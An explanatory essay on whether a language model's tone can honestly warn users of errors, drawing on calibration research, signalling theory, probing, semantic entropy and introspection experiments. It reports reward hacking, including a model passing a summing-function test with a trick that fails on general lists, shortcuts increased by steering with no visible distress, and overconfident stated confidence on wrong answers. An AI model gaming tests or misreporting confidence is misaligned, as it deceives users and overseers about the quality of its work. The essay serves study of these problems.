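# Can a language model's tone tell users how reliable it is?

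## What it would take for tone to be an honest signal

The tone of a language model's answer is its wording, apart from what the answer asserts. The same claim can sound confident, hesitant, calm or strained. People often convey warnings through tone. If a plumber says "that should hold" in a doubtful voice, the customer has a reason to check the pipe again. Whether a model's tone gives users a comparable warning, or could with different training, depends on facts about models and on the older question of why anyone should trust a signal that is easy to fake.

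Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a test in which the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers within a time limit too tight for any honest solution. Its first attempt was correct but too slow. It then worked out that the lists in the test suite all shared a mathematical property, and wrote a version that used this property to pass the tests but didn't work for lists in general. If the model then reported in a calm tone that all tests pass, the report would be true. Nothing in its content would alert the user to the problem, so any warning would have to come from the tone.

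Users would want a warning of both errors and shortcuts. An error is a wrong answer, and the model may contain no sign that the answer is wrong. A shortcut passes a task's check without doing what the user asked, and the model has usually had to find the trick before using it. Researchers call it reward hacking when the model games a test or a score. Tone might warn users through hedges or strain. A hedge is a word or phrase that marks doubt, such as "I think" or "probably". *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) defines hedging language as wording that softens a statement, and other papers call hedges epistemic markers. A strained tone expresses frustration, distress or desperation.

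### How a model comes by its wording

Developers build a model in two broad stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next word well across an enormous body of mostly human writing. Predicting well requires some grasp of how a writer's state of mind affects the text. Anthropic points out that an angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one. Presumably, someone who knows an answer also writes differently from someone who is guessing. In post-training, developers turn this text predictor into an assistant. People or other programs score its answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

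To write a reply, the model computes a probability for every possible next word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Each step involves numerical activity inside the network, called activations, which researchers study with probes and steering. A probe is a simple classifier, or just a direction in the space of activations, used to read some property from them. Steering means adding a direction to the activations to see how the model's behaviour changes.

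In Anthropic's work on emotion, researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, fed the stories back through the model, and extracted a direction for each emotion from the activations. They then gave the model messages from a user who had taken some Tylenol and wanted advice, changing only the dose. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" direction became more active and the "calm" direction less active, before the model had written any of its reply. But an internal state like this may not show in the text. Steering the model with the "desperate" direction led it to take more shortcuts, in some cases with no visible emotion in the writing.

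### Calibration, discrimination and faithfulness

Most research on warnings of error starts from a model's internal confidence in a claim. Researchers estimate it from the probabilities the model assigns to its words, how often it gives the same answer when asked again, or its activations. "The model's confidence is good" can mean three things, which people often confuse.

Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are right. If a model states 70% confidence in each answer in a batch, 70% of them should be correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps between each bin's average confidence and its accuracy, giving bins with more answers more weight.

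Discrimination is how well a signal separates wrong answers from right ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

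A model can have good calibration without a high AUROC, or the reverse. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and writes "70% sure" beside every answer. Its calibration is perfect, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Another model writes "99%" beside every right answer and "95%" beside every wrong one. Its AUROC is 1, but every answer it marks "95%" is wrong. AUROC measures only ranking, so, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes, a model that inflates all its confidences by the same amount keeps the same score.

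Measurements show the difference between calibration and discrimination. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the confidence a model states, the agreement among its repeated answers, and a signal from inside the network. Their calibration errors were nearly the same, at 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037, though the three figures came from partly different sets of questions. But agreement among answers had more than double the resolution of stated confidence. Resolution is the part of a forecast's score that reflects how well it tells cases apart. Discrimination is also harder to achieve than calibration. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts typical AUROC values for factual questions between 0.70 and 0.85. In its simulation at 0.71, a model that began with 25% errors withheld its least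 confident answers until only 5% of those it still gave were wrong, which meant withholding 52% of its correct answers.

Faithfulness is the match between the confidence a model's wording conveys and its internal confidence, whether or not the answer is right. The idea in this form goes back to *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024), which scores each answer by the gap between how decisive it sounds and how confident the model is. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) describe a failure in which a model gives different answers when asked the same question repeatedly, but hedges none of them. A well-calibrated model can still be unfaithful. *The Polite Liar* (2025) observes that a model may be right 70% of the time when its internal probability is 70%, and still phrase all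 those answers as certainties. The user then never sees the calibrated probabilities.

Faithfulness also doesn't protect against error. Suppose we ask a model for the capital of Australia in ten separate conversations, and it answers Sydney nine times and Canberra once. Its internal confidence in Sydney is about 0.9. If it writes "almost certainly Sydney", and readers take "almost certainly" to mean about 90%, the wording is perfectly faithful but the answer is wrong. If the model uses the same wording on 100 questions, always with internal confidence of 0.9, and gets 60 right, faithfulness is still perfect, but calibration is off by 30 points and AUROC is 0.5, since every answer has the same confidence. For this reason, *MetaFaith* (2025) scores the match between confidence and wording separately from the match between confidence and accuracy.

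For a yes-or-no sign such as a hedge there is a simpler measure, the likelihood ratio: P(hedge | wrong) / P(hedge | right), or how many times more often hedges turn up on wrong answers than on right ones. Say a model answers 100 questions, gets 25 wrong, and hedges on 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. The ratio is 3. There are 15 hedged wrong answers and 15 hedged right ones, so a hedge raises the chance of error from 25% to 50%. Of the 70 unhedged answers, 10 are wrong, or 14%. The AUROC comes to 0.70. (Draw one wrong and one right answer: 48% of the time only the wrong one has a hedge, 8% of the time only the right one does, and the other 44% are ties, which count half.)

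*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports hedges in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones, a ratio of about 2.2. A model that hedged on 60% of both would sound humbler, but its ratio would be 1, so its hedges wouldn't help users tell wrong answers from right ones.

### What keeps a signal honest

None of this explains why hedges should go with wrong answers, since a model can easily add them or leave them out. Biologists and economists have studied the general problem for half a century, asking why a receiver would believe a sender that gains by exaggerating. Here, an honest signal means one that stays informative, either because of what produces it or because of the sender's incentives.

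Some signs are physically hard to fake, and biologists call them indices. *The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019) mentions the calls of toads and stags, which reliably indicate body size, apparently because a small animal lacks the anatomy to make a big animal's call. The economist Michael Spence made a related distinction in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). He used "index" for any visible attribute that a job applicant cannot alter, such as age, and "signal" for one the applicant can alter, such as education. A model's tone is a signal in Spence's sense, because developers can alter it.

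When a signal can be faked, people may still be deterred if faking it would leave them worse off. In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that the peacock's tail is a believable sign of quality because it is a burden. The idea was controversial until Alan Grafen published a model in 1990 in which each increase in display harms low-quality males more than high-quality males. Spence had already made much the same argument about people. In his example, less capable workers produce 1 and more capable workers produce 2, but employers cannot tell them apart. Education adds nothing to output, but an amount y costs less capable workers y and more capable workers only y/2. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less capable worker who studies ends up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 available without studying. A more capable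 worker who studies ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than 1. So only the more capable workers study, which confirms the employers' belief that educated workers produce more. Any threshold between 1 and 2 works. If education cost both groups the same, both would make the same choice, and employers could not use it to tell them apart.

The difference in cost keeps signals honest in that example, and the amount of cost is secondary. Penn and Számadó argue that biologists misread Grafen for decades as having shown that honest signals must be wasteful, when his model shows that cheating must be relatively costly. Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, illustrate this with a toy case in which signalling is free up to one's true quality and fatal above it. Everyone then signals truthfully and no one incurs a cost. Számadó,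 Zachar and colleagues (2023) state the correction in the title of a later paper, *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*.

Words are a harder case, since "certainly" takes no more effort than "possibly". Economists call messages that take no effort to send and bind nobody cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that cheap talk can still inform when the two sides want similar things, but only coarsely, with the sender reporting which of several ranges the truth falls in. In a standard version of the model, an answer's reliability is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and the sender always prefers that the user believe the answer is 0.1 more reliable than it is. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between what the user believes and what that side wants the user to believe. They can then sustain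 at most two tones, one for reliability below 0.3 and one for reliability above it. Once the preferred exaggeration reaches 0.25, tone carries no information.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) argues that advice from a language model is best treated as cheap talk, because the model writes after seeing the relevant input and cannot commit to a signalling policy that outsiders verify. Human speech is cheap talk too, yet people rely on it daily, often with strangers whose interests differ from theirs. Lachmann and colleagues explain this with sparrows. A male sparrow's dark throat patch advertises fighting ability and takes almost no resources to grow. Rivals can test it by starting a fight, and they attack birds whose patches exaggerate. A peahen has no such test, because the quality of a mate's genes shows up only in their offspring, so the peacock's signal has to be a burden to produce. Human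 language works like the sparrow's patch, because listeners check claims, punish liars and tell each other who is unreliable. According to *How online misinformation works* (2025), species from ground squirrels to vervet monkeys also ignore or ostracise individuals that often give unreliable signals.

Listeners punish overstatement more than understatement. Lachmann and colleagues imagine a used-car dealer selling a car that gets 20 miles per gallon. A buyer who was told "30" and finds out the truth will be angry and may sue. A buyer who was told "10" will probably let it go, though that claim was just as false. They also say that signals requiring little effort should fail in one-off encounters, on matters the listener cannot verify, and wherever a liar gains more from the lie than they expect to lose through punishment. Much chatbot use meets at least the second condition, because people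 often ask about things they cannot easily check.

Reputation is of limited help in making tone an honest signal. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) lists reputation and repeated interaction among the things that can make cheap talk credible. But *The Confidence Game* (2026), which applies this literature to miscalibrated AI, also cites models in which a sender's wish to appear well informed interferes with communication. An assistant whose developer wants it to look knowledgeable is in roughly the same position as that sender.

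### Why a human pause is informative

Human hesitation is a useful comparison because it is partly an index and partly a choice. *Using uh and um in spontaneous speaking* (Clark and Fox Tree, 2002) describes a 1993 study in which the psychologists Smith and Clark asked 25 students 40 questions each in conversation, such as which sport awards the Stanley Cup. When students used no filler, they reached their answer an average of 2.23 seconds after the question ended. When they said "uh", they took 2.65 seconds, and when they said "um", they took 8.83. A memory search that is going badly takes longer, and in a live conversation the speaker cannot hide the delay.

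Listeners can pick up a speaker's "feeling of knowing", the sense that one does or doesn't know something. In *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, Brennan and Williams (1995) recorded people answering general-knowledge questions and measured this feeling in each speaker. Other people then listened to the replies and judged how likely the speaker was to know the answer. Rising intonation and longer delays lowered the ratings of answers. Delay had the opposite effect on replies such as "I don't know", where a slow reply suggested that the speaker nearly had the answer. The ratings changed in the same way when the researchers edited recordings to make the delay either one second or five, so the delay itself affected the ratings. Because listeners are detecting the speaker's sense of knowing, a speaker who confidently misremembers will still sound as if they know.

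Some psychologists treat "um" as an automatic by-product of trouble in speaking, but Clark and Fox Tree argue that it is an ordinary English word that speakers choose in order to announce a delay. In recorded British conversations, a further delay followed "um" 61% of the time and "uh" 29% of the time, and the pauses after "um" were longer. Speakers seem to monitor their own planning, notice trouble coming, and choose "uh" for a smaller problem or "um" for a larger one.

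The same distinction applies to language models. In direct expression, an internal state changes the model's wording without the model having to notice that state. For example, an unsure state might make "probably" a likelier next word simply because people write it more often when they are guessing. In introspection, the model reports an internal state because of that state, rather than by inferring it from the visible text. This requires some process in the model that registers the state and bases the report on it. Direct expression needs less machinery, and a hedge produced that way would be closer to the stag's call. Unlike the call, though, the hedge isn't tied to the underlying state by anatomy, so training can make "probably" rarer while leaving the unsure state as it was.

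Text also leaves out pitch and audible pauses, the parts of hesitation that are hardest to fake. It may still include an "um", but not the silence around it. A model does roughly the same amount of computation for each word whether it is right or wrong, so how long a user waits depends more on the length of the text and the load on the servers than on whether the answer is correct. Models that write out their reasoning before answering are a partial exception. The human writing that models learn from also hides hesitation, since writers can stop for an hour in mid-sentence and delete their false starts.

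### When hedging pays

If no physical constraint makes a model hedge more when it is more likely to be wrong, its training incentives have to. Suppose that in training, a confident tone adds b points of approval to an answer's score compared with a hedged version, but subtracts p points if the scorer catches an error. If the answer is wrong with probability e, and the scorer catches an error with probability d, the confident version scores b − e·d·p more than the hedged version on average. Hedging therefore scores higher only if e·d·p is greater than b.

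Suppose an answer has an even chance of being wrong (e = 0.5), the bonus for a confident tone is b = 1, and the penalty for a caught error is p = 10. If graders catch one error in ten, the expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.5, which is less than the bonus, so a confident tone scores better than hedging. If they catch three in ten, the expected penalty is 1.5, and hedging scores better. Only the share of errors caught, d, differs between the two cases, and hedging starts to score better once d exceeds 0.2.

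Under the formula, a model gains from hedging only when an answer's chance of error is above b/(d·p). At d = 0.1 that threshold is 1, so hedging has no advantage even on an answer that is certain to be wrong, and every answer sounds confident. At d = 0.3 the threshold is one third, so a hedge marks answers with more than a one-in-three chance of error. A much larger penalty would make hedges less informative. With d = 0.3 and p = 100, the threshold falls to about 3%, and a model that works on hard questions would hedge nearly everything, which leaves the user about as uninformed as if it hedged nothing. Spence's condition applies here too, because the expected penalty for sounding sure, e·d·p, is higher for worse answers, provided that somebody checks them.

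The "sender" in the example is the training process, which tries out many wordings and makes the ones that score better more likely. The model doesn't do the sum itself, and it can end up sounding confident about everything without anything in it that resembles a wish to mislead. Because training is the sender, d is the rate of checking during training. A mistake that a user catches a year later brings no penalty unless the complaint gets into the data for the next round. Where a test suite is the only grader, as it may be for coding tasks, d is zero for a shortcut like the one with the list of numbers, because the shortcut passes the tests.

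The example leaves out that graders may also mark down a hedged answer that turns out wrong, which reduces the penalty that hedging avoids and makes the confident tone harder to train away. The example also works only if training can attach hedges specifically to risky answers, which requires something inside the model to differ between risky answers and safe ones.

### The four links

Tone can warn a user of error only if four conditions hold. The model needs an internal state that tracks error. That state has to affect the wording, either directly or through introspection. Training has to preserve that effect. And the user has to interpret the wording correctly. A warning about shortcuts has the same requirements, except that the internal state has to track the shortcut.

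Information about errors can be lost between the model's internal state and its tone, and again between its tone and the user's doubts, and these losses compound. Suppose an internal state is active on 70% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, a gap of 50 points. After training, the model hedges 60% of the time when the state is active and 10% when it is not, another gap of 50 points. The user doubts 50% of hedged answers and 10% of unhedged ones, a gap of 40 points. If each step depends only on the one before, the gaps multiply. The model hedges on 45% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, and the user doubts 28% of wrong answers and 18% of right ones, a gap of 10 points. The AUROC falls from 0.75 for the internal state to 0.55 for the user's doubts. If training had instead cut hedging to 10% whether or not the state was active, the user would doubt right and wrong answers equally often,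 however well the state tracked error.

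## What models hold inside about their own likelihood of error

Models have internal states that partly track their errors. Researchers have found useful signals in the probabilities a model assigns to its words, in how much its answers vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly, and in its activations. But these signals are weakest for false claims that the model would make every time it was asked, which are probably the claims users most need to be warned about.

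### Token probabilities

Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The simplest measure of confidence multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, so a two-token name with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 scores 0.72. Another measure is entropy, which is zero when one candidate for the next token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads across other candidates.

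In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues tried a less direct measure, P(True). They showed a model its own answer, asked whether it was true, and took the probability it assigned to the word "True" as its confidence. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026), Yeom, Sok and colleagues credit Kadavath's team with showing that pretrained models are well calibrated when asked in the right way.

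Chat assistants are less well calibrated than the models they are built from. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six models before and after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points but calibration error by 13.1. Adding the chat format most people use brought the total rise in calibration error to 15.8 points.

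Token probabilities also pick out errors better on some subjects than on others. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and found that token entropy had an AUROC of 0.76 on biographies. Its average on eight other test sets was 0.66, ranging from 0.59 for events to 0.73 for movies.

Part of the trouble is that token probabilities mix doubt about the answer with doubt about how to phrase it. Yeom and colleagues give the example of a question whose answer was St Basil's Cathedral. The model gave about half of its probability to openings of the right answer, but split it among "Saint" (0.244), "C" (0.131) and "St" (0.115). The most likely single token was therefore "Mos" (0.312), the start of a wrong answer.

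### Agreement among repeated answers

Researchers can get round the phrasing problem by asking the same question several times and comparing what the answers claim. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, did this for 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each sentence s in an answer, they drew K more answers to the same question and computed:

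conf(s) = 1 − (1/K) × (number of K resampled answers that contradict s)

Suppose a model writes that a bridge opened in 1932. We ask ten more times, and seven answers give 1932 while three give other years. The model's confidence in its sentence is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. Liu and Cohan count an unclear answer as half a contradiction, so if one of those three answers had left out the year, the result would be 1 − 2.5/10 = 0.75. They used 20 samples but note that ten are generally enough for methods like this. Another language model classified which answers contradicted the sentence, and its results matched human judgements in 98% of the cases they checked.

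A model can give the same answer consistently and still be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) put 48 questions from GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, to several of Anthropic's Claude models ten times each. Opus, the largest, had an average agreement of 0.94, but its most common answer was right only 58% of the time, compared with 63% for the mid-sized Sonnet. The difference between the two models is about two questions and could easily be luck, but the 36-point gap between Opus's agreement and its accuracy is too large to be luck. Agreement was also a weaker sign of a right answer in Opus than in Sonnet, and the study found a similar pattern among OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models.

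### Semantic entropy

Agreement scores one claim at a time. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues took further in *Nature* in 2024, scores the whole spread of answers to a question. The researcher samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy of the groups, −Σ p ln p, where p is each group's share of the answers. (Two answers mean the same if each implies the other.)

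In the bridge example, if seven of the ten answers give 1932 and three give 1930, the semantic entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or 0.61. If the three dissenting answers each give a different year, it rises to 0.94, although agreement with 1932 is still 0.7. The entropy ranges from 0 for ten identical answers to 2.30 for ten different ones.

Results since then have been mixed. In *From Signals to Transfer*, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.69 on biographies and averaged 0.63 elsewhere, slightly worse than plain token entropy, which needs no resampling. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports 0.70 on one set of questions and 0.46 on another, though the second figure is within the margin of error of chance.

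Entropy of any kind measures how settled a model's output is, not whether it is true. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can invent something with low entropy. A model trained to decline unanswerable questions also writes "I don't know" with low entropy, so entropy doesn't separate its honest refusals from its confident facts. On questions that called for citations, entropy tended to be lower for wrong answers than for correct ones.

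A model normally writes one answer without first sampling others to compare, so its wording can reflect uncertainty only if that uncertainty is present in the model as it writes. There is some evidence that it is. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026) describes semantic entropy probes, which estimate semantic entropy from a model's activations without resampling. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that pretrained models, even those with under a billion parameters, are well calibrated over the meanings of their answers. Its explanation is that calibration depends on whether the model can predict, before it starts to write, how likely it is to give each possible answer. In the same experiments, post-training could break this calibration, and so could letting the model reason in writing first.

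### Probes for correctness

Researchers can also train a probe to predict errors directly. They give a model many problems, mark each attempt right or wrong, and save the model's activations from one point in the text. They then fit a classifier to predict the marks from the activations and test it on new problems.

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) probes a model as it judges computer programs, using the activations at the last token before its verdict. One probe is a logistic regression, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Another uses problems that have both a passing and a failing program. It subtracts one program's activations from the other's and finds the direction along which these differences mostly lie.

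Some information about likely error is present before a model starts to answer. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used a model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it had written any code, to predict whether the code would pass its tests, with an AUROC of 0.88. Prompt length alone gave 0.66, presumably because longer tasks tend to be harder, so the researchers removed whatever in the activations varied in proportion to length. But difficulty shows in other ways too, so a probe could still do well on this test by recognising hard tasks, without detecting anything wrong with a particular program. That may not matter much for tone, since hedging on hard tasks would still help users who cannot tell which tasks are hard.

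Probes seem to predict more accurately whether a model will be right when the model is larger. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) trained probes to predict whether models would get mathematics problems right, and measured them with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. The score fell from 0.157 for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, to 0.121 for Qwen3-14B. Some of that improvement could come from the larger model getting more problems right, because outcomes that are nearly always the same are easier to predict.

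However, *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) cites 2025 work in which probes transferred between similar tasks, such as different kinds of factual recall, but failed between very different ones. The researchers concluded that models have several distinct notions of truthfulness. If so, a model that learned to hedge based on one of them would give useful warnings on some tasks but not others.

A successful probe also shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it or that its hedges reflect it. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found a signal of failure in Llama-3.1-8B's activations and tried 29 ways of steering the model to fix the errors, without success. About 88% of the signal lay in directions that the model also needed for the task, and erasing it made the model less accurate. So a developer may find it hard to connect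 such a signal to the model's wording without disturbing the answer.

### Errors made without doubt

A model that firmly holds a false belief gives the same wrong answer each time. If the model that mistook Sydney for Australia's capital had named Sydney in all ten conversations, agreement would be 1 and semantic entropy 0, as for a well-known fact, so a tone that matched these measures would express no doubt.

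Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common such errors are. They sampled 15 more answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original wrong answer. As models got larger, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, but self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. They then tested how well each signal separated each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the range of AUROC values across four models, all from around 2024, and two sets of questions.

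| Signal | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe, same question set as in training | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, different question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Semantic entropy fails here almost by definition, because it measures disagreement among samples and the researchers selected errors on which the samples all agreed. More surprisingly, probes still do fairly well. They may be detecting the kinds of question that models tend to get wrong, or real uncertainty that sampling missed.

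Sampling can easily miss a model's internal doubt. Tan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, which squares the ratio between any two token probabilities and so makes the likelier token even more likely. Suppose a single token decides between two answers, and the model gives the wrong one a 90% probability and the right one 10%. At this temperature it produces the right answer only about 1% of the time, and all 15 samples miss it in 83% of cases. We would then call the error self-consistent, even though the model gave the right answer a 10% probability.

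Changing the question may bring out knowledge that a model's first answer didn't show. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) sorts confident wrong answers by whether any rewording, instruction or sampling setting gets the model to answer correctly. If one does, the model had the knowledge but the original question didn't elicit it.

Yeom and colleagues looked for the same thing in token probabilities. They examined nine instruction-tuned models from 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. Depending on the model, in 16% to 47% of wrong answers it had given at least 0.2 probability to tokens that could begin the right answer. The share rose with model size. These percentages count the wrong answers that met this threshold and don't measure how much a model knew each time it erred.

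In about four-fifths of these cases, the model wrote a first token that fit the correct answer and then went wrong, as when the answer was Adam Smith and it wrote Adam Levine. The probability it gave "Adam" may have reflected Levine rather than Smith. The share is 3% to 10% if we count only cases where the model chose a different first token. In those cases, instruction tuning made the models more confident in the wrong token. Its probability rose from 0.31 in the smallest tuned Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest, but stayed near 0.30 in untuned models of every size.

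Newer models still report high confidence in most of their wrong answers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six labs, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and found that 72% of the wrong answers came with a stated confidence of 80 or more out of 100. These figures can't show whether the models had internal doubts that they didn't report.

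For errors with no internal trace, better training of tone would not help, and the warning has to come from elsewhere, possibly from another model. The larger Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore fed one model's answers to a second model and trained a probe on the second model's activations. Combining the two models' probes improved detection of self-consistent errors in every test. In one case, with a much larger second model, the best combination used only the second model's activations.

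### A direction for how well things are going

The signals so far concern particular answers. In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) describe a broader signal, the model's internal estimate of how well or badly it is doing relative to its goals. They call this estimate functional welfare and don't claim that the model experiences anything.

The researchers trained models to walk through a maze by text. At each step, the model read which emoji lay in each direction and chose where to go. One emoji brought a reward, another a penalty, and a third a very small negative reward. The researchers chose emoji with no good or bad associations so that the training would carry as little meaning as possible beyond the reward itself. To find a "reward" direction, they averaged the model's activations over routes that ended on the rewarded emoji and subtracted the average over other routes.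 They found a "punishment" direction in the same way, using the penalised emoji, and the two directions were nearly opposite.

Steering with these directions affected behaviour that had nothing to do with mazes. According to Williams's summary in *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), the punishment direction made the model's words more negative, lowered its reported confidence, and made it refuse more requests and backtrack more, abandoning a line of reasoning to start again. The reward direction had the opposite effects. Both directions also worked on models that had not been trained in the maze, and Han and colleagues observed the effects in models with no post-training. They conclude that training in the maze used a direction that was already there. The results held when they swapped the emoji, changed the model family or used a different training algorithm.

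Without steering, the reward direction was more active when models answered mathematics and general-knowledge questions correctly, and the punishment direction was more active when they answered incorrectly.

This suggests how tone could be informative without introspection. If the same internal state makes a model's tone gloomier and makes the model less sure and more likely to abandon its approach, readers can learn something about its behaviour from the gloomy tone. The tone would express the state directly, as learned in pretraining, so nobody would have to train the model to hedge.

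But steering shows only what happens when researchers raise or lower the state themselves. Suppose that steering by 10 units raises the share of hedged answers from 10% to 60%, and that in ordinary use the state differs by only half a unit between right and wrong answers. If the effect is proportional, that difference would raise hedging only from 10% to 12.5%, and no user would notice. The steering experiment would give the same result even if the state did not differ at all between right and wrong answers.

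*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on such states, gives reason to expect this kind of gap. It found that naturally occurring states were weaker and less consistent than steered ones. It lists the effects Han and colleagues found on confidence, backtracking and refusals as shown only through steering. In another study it cites, steering models along a "pain" direction raised the rate of harmful choices from 0–4% to 25–75%. When the researchers activated the same direction through the conversation instead, the model never chose the harmful option.

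Steering also doesn't establish what the state is. Williams argues that states like these might be closer to beliefs about whether a goal has been met than to anything like pleasure or displeasure. A belief that things are going badly would be just as useful as displeasure for warning of error. To show that tone conveys this warning in ordinary use, researchers would have to measure the state across many normal answers, without steering, and check whether it predicts both the wording and the errors.

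Shortcuts are a harder case, because the state depends on whether the model is meeting its own goals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 once found a trick that passed the tests for a function that adds up a list, but the user wanted a function that works. If the model's goal had become passing the tests, the trick would count as success, and the state might make the model's report more cheerful.

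## Whether models can notice and report their own states

An internal state that tracks errors could affect a model's wording directly, or the model could notice the state through introspection and report it. Introspection would be more useful because the model could then say what it was unsure about and answer follow-up questions. But researchers disagree about whether current models can introspect at all.

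### Why asking the model is not enough

Suppose a model gives the date of a treaty, the user asks how sure it is, and the model replies that it hesitated between two years. Two years may really have competed inside the network, or the model may have written this because people often admit to some doubt when asked how sure they are. The reply would read the same either way, and further questions would only produce more text of the same kind. Lindsey (2026) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that training data includes many examples of people describing their own thoughts, so a model can imitate introspection whether or not it is capable of it.

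Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, counts a self-report as introspective only if it meets four criteria. It has to be accurate. It has to be grounded, meaning that a different internal state would have led to a different report. A model that calls itself a transformer-based language model is accurate, but it may only be repeating what it learned in training. The state also has to influence the report internally, not through text the model has already written and can read back. Finally, the report has to come from an internal representation of the state. If researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love" and then ask what it is thinking about, it might answer "I am thinking about love" only because the question makes the opening words natural and the stimulation makes "love" likely. The answer would be correct, but the model would not have represented its own state before producing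 the word.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for tests of introspection. The first is privileged access, which means that nobody should be able to pass the test using only the text the model was given. If a question is obviously hard, any reader could guess that the model may get it wrong, so a model's saying "I may be wrong about this" doesn't show that it has access to its own states. The second is what they call second-order computation, which means that the report has to come from a representation about another internal state, such as "my answer was a guess". At a minimum, a test should show that the model responds to that internal state in particular, not just to anything unusual.

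Accurate reports alone don't show that a model is doing second-order computation. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. This rule could reliably detect tampering without monitoring anything in their sense of the word.

A tone can be useful without meeting such a strict standard. If a rule like that added a hedge whenever an answer was likely to be wrong, the hedge would help users whether or not it counted as introspection. Privileged access still matters, though, because users can often see for themselves that a question is hard.

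### Concept injection

Lindsey's main experiment uses steering and tests whether the model can detect it. For each of 50 words, such as "bread" or "oceans", Lindsey asked a Claude model to talk about the word, recorded the model's activations just before it replied, and subtracted the average activations for other words. This left a direction that represents the concept.

In a new conversation, Lindsey told the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its network and do so on some trials but not others. Lindsey then asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. On injection trials, Lindsey added a direction representing a concept to the model's activations from just before this question until the end of the reply. A trial counted as a success if the reply was coherent, claimed a detection and named the right concept. The model also had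 to claim the detection before mentioning the concept, since otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own text.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two most capable models in the study, succeeded on about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the best injection strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. None of the publicly released Claude models gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection. Injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no, so a general bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the result.

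If 25 of a model's 100 answers were wrong, and it reported its errors as well as Opus 4.1 reported injections, it would flag five of the wrong answers and none of the right ones. Users could rely on every warning, but 20 of the 95 answers without a warning (21%) would still be wrong, which is hardly better than the original 25%. The AUROC would be 0.60.

Ordinary errors would probably be harder for a model to detect than injections, because an injection is an artificial disturbance and Lindsey's prompt told the model to look for one. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but just two of the 50 replies suggested introspection.

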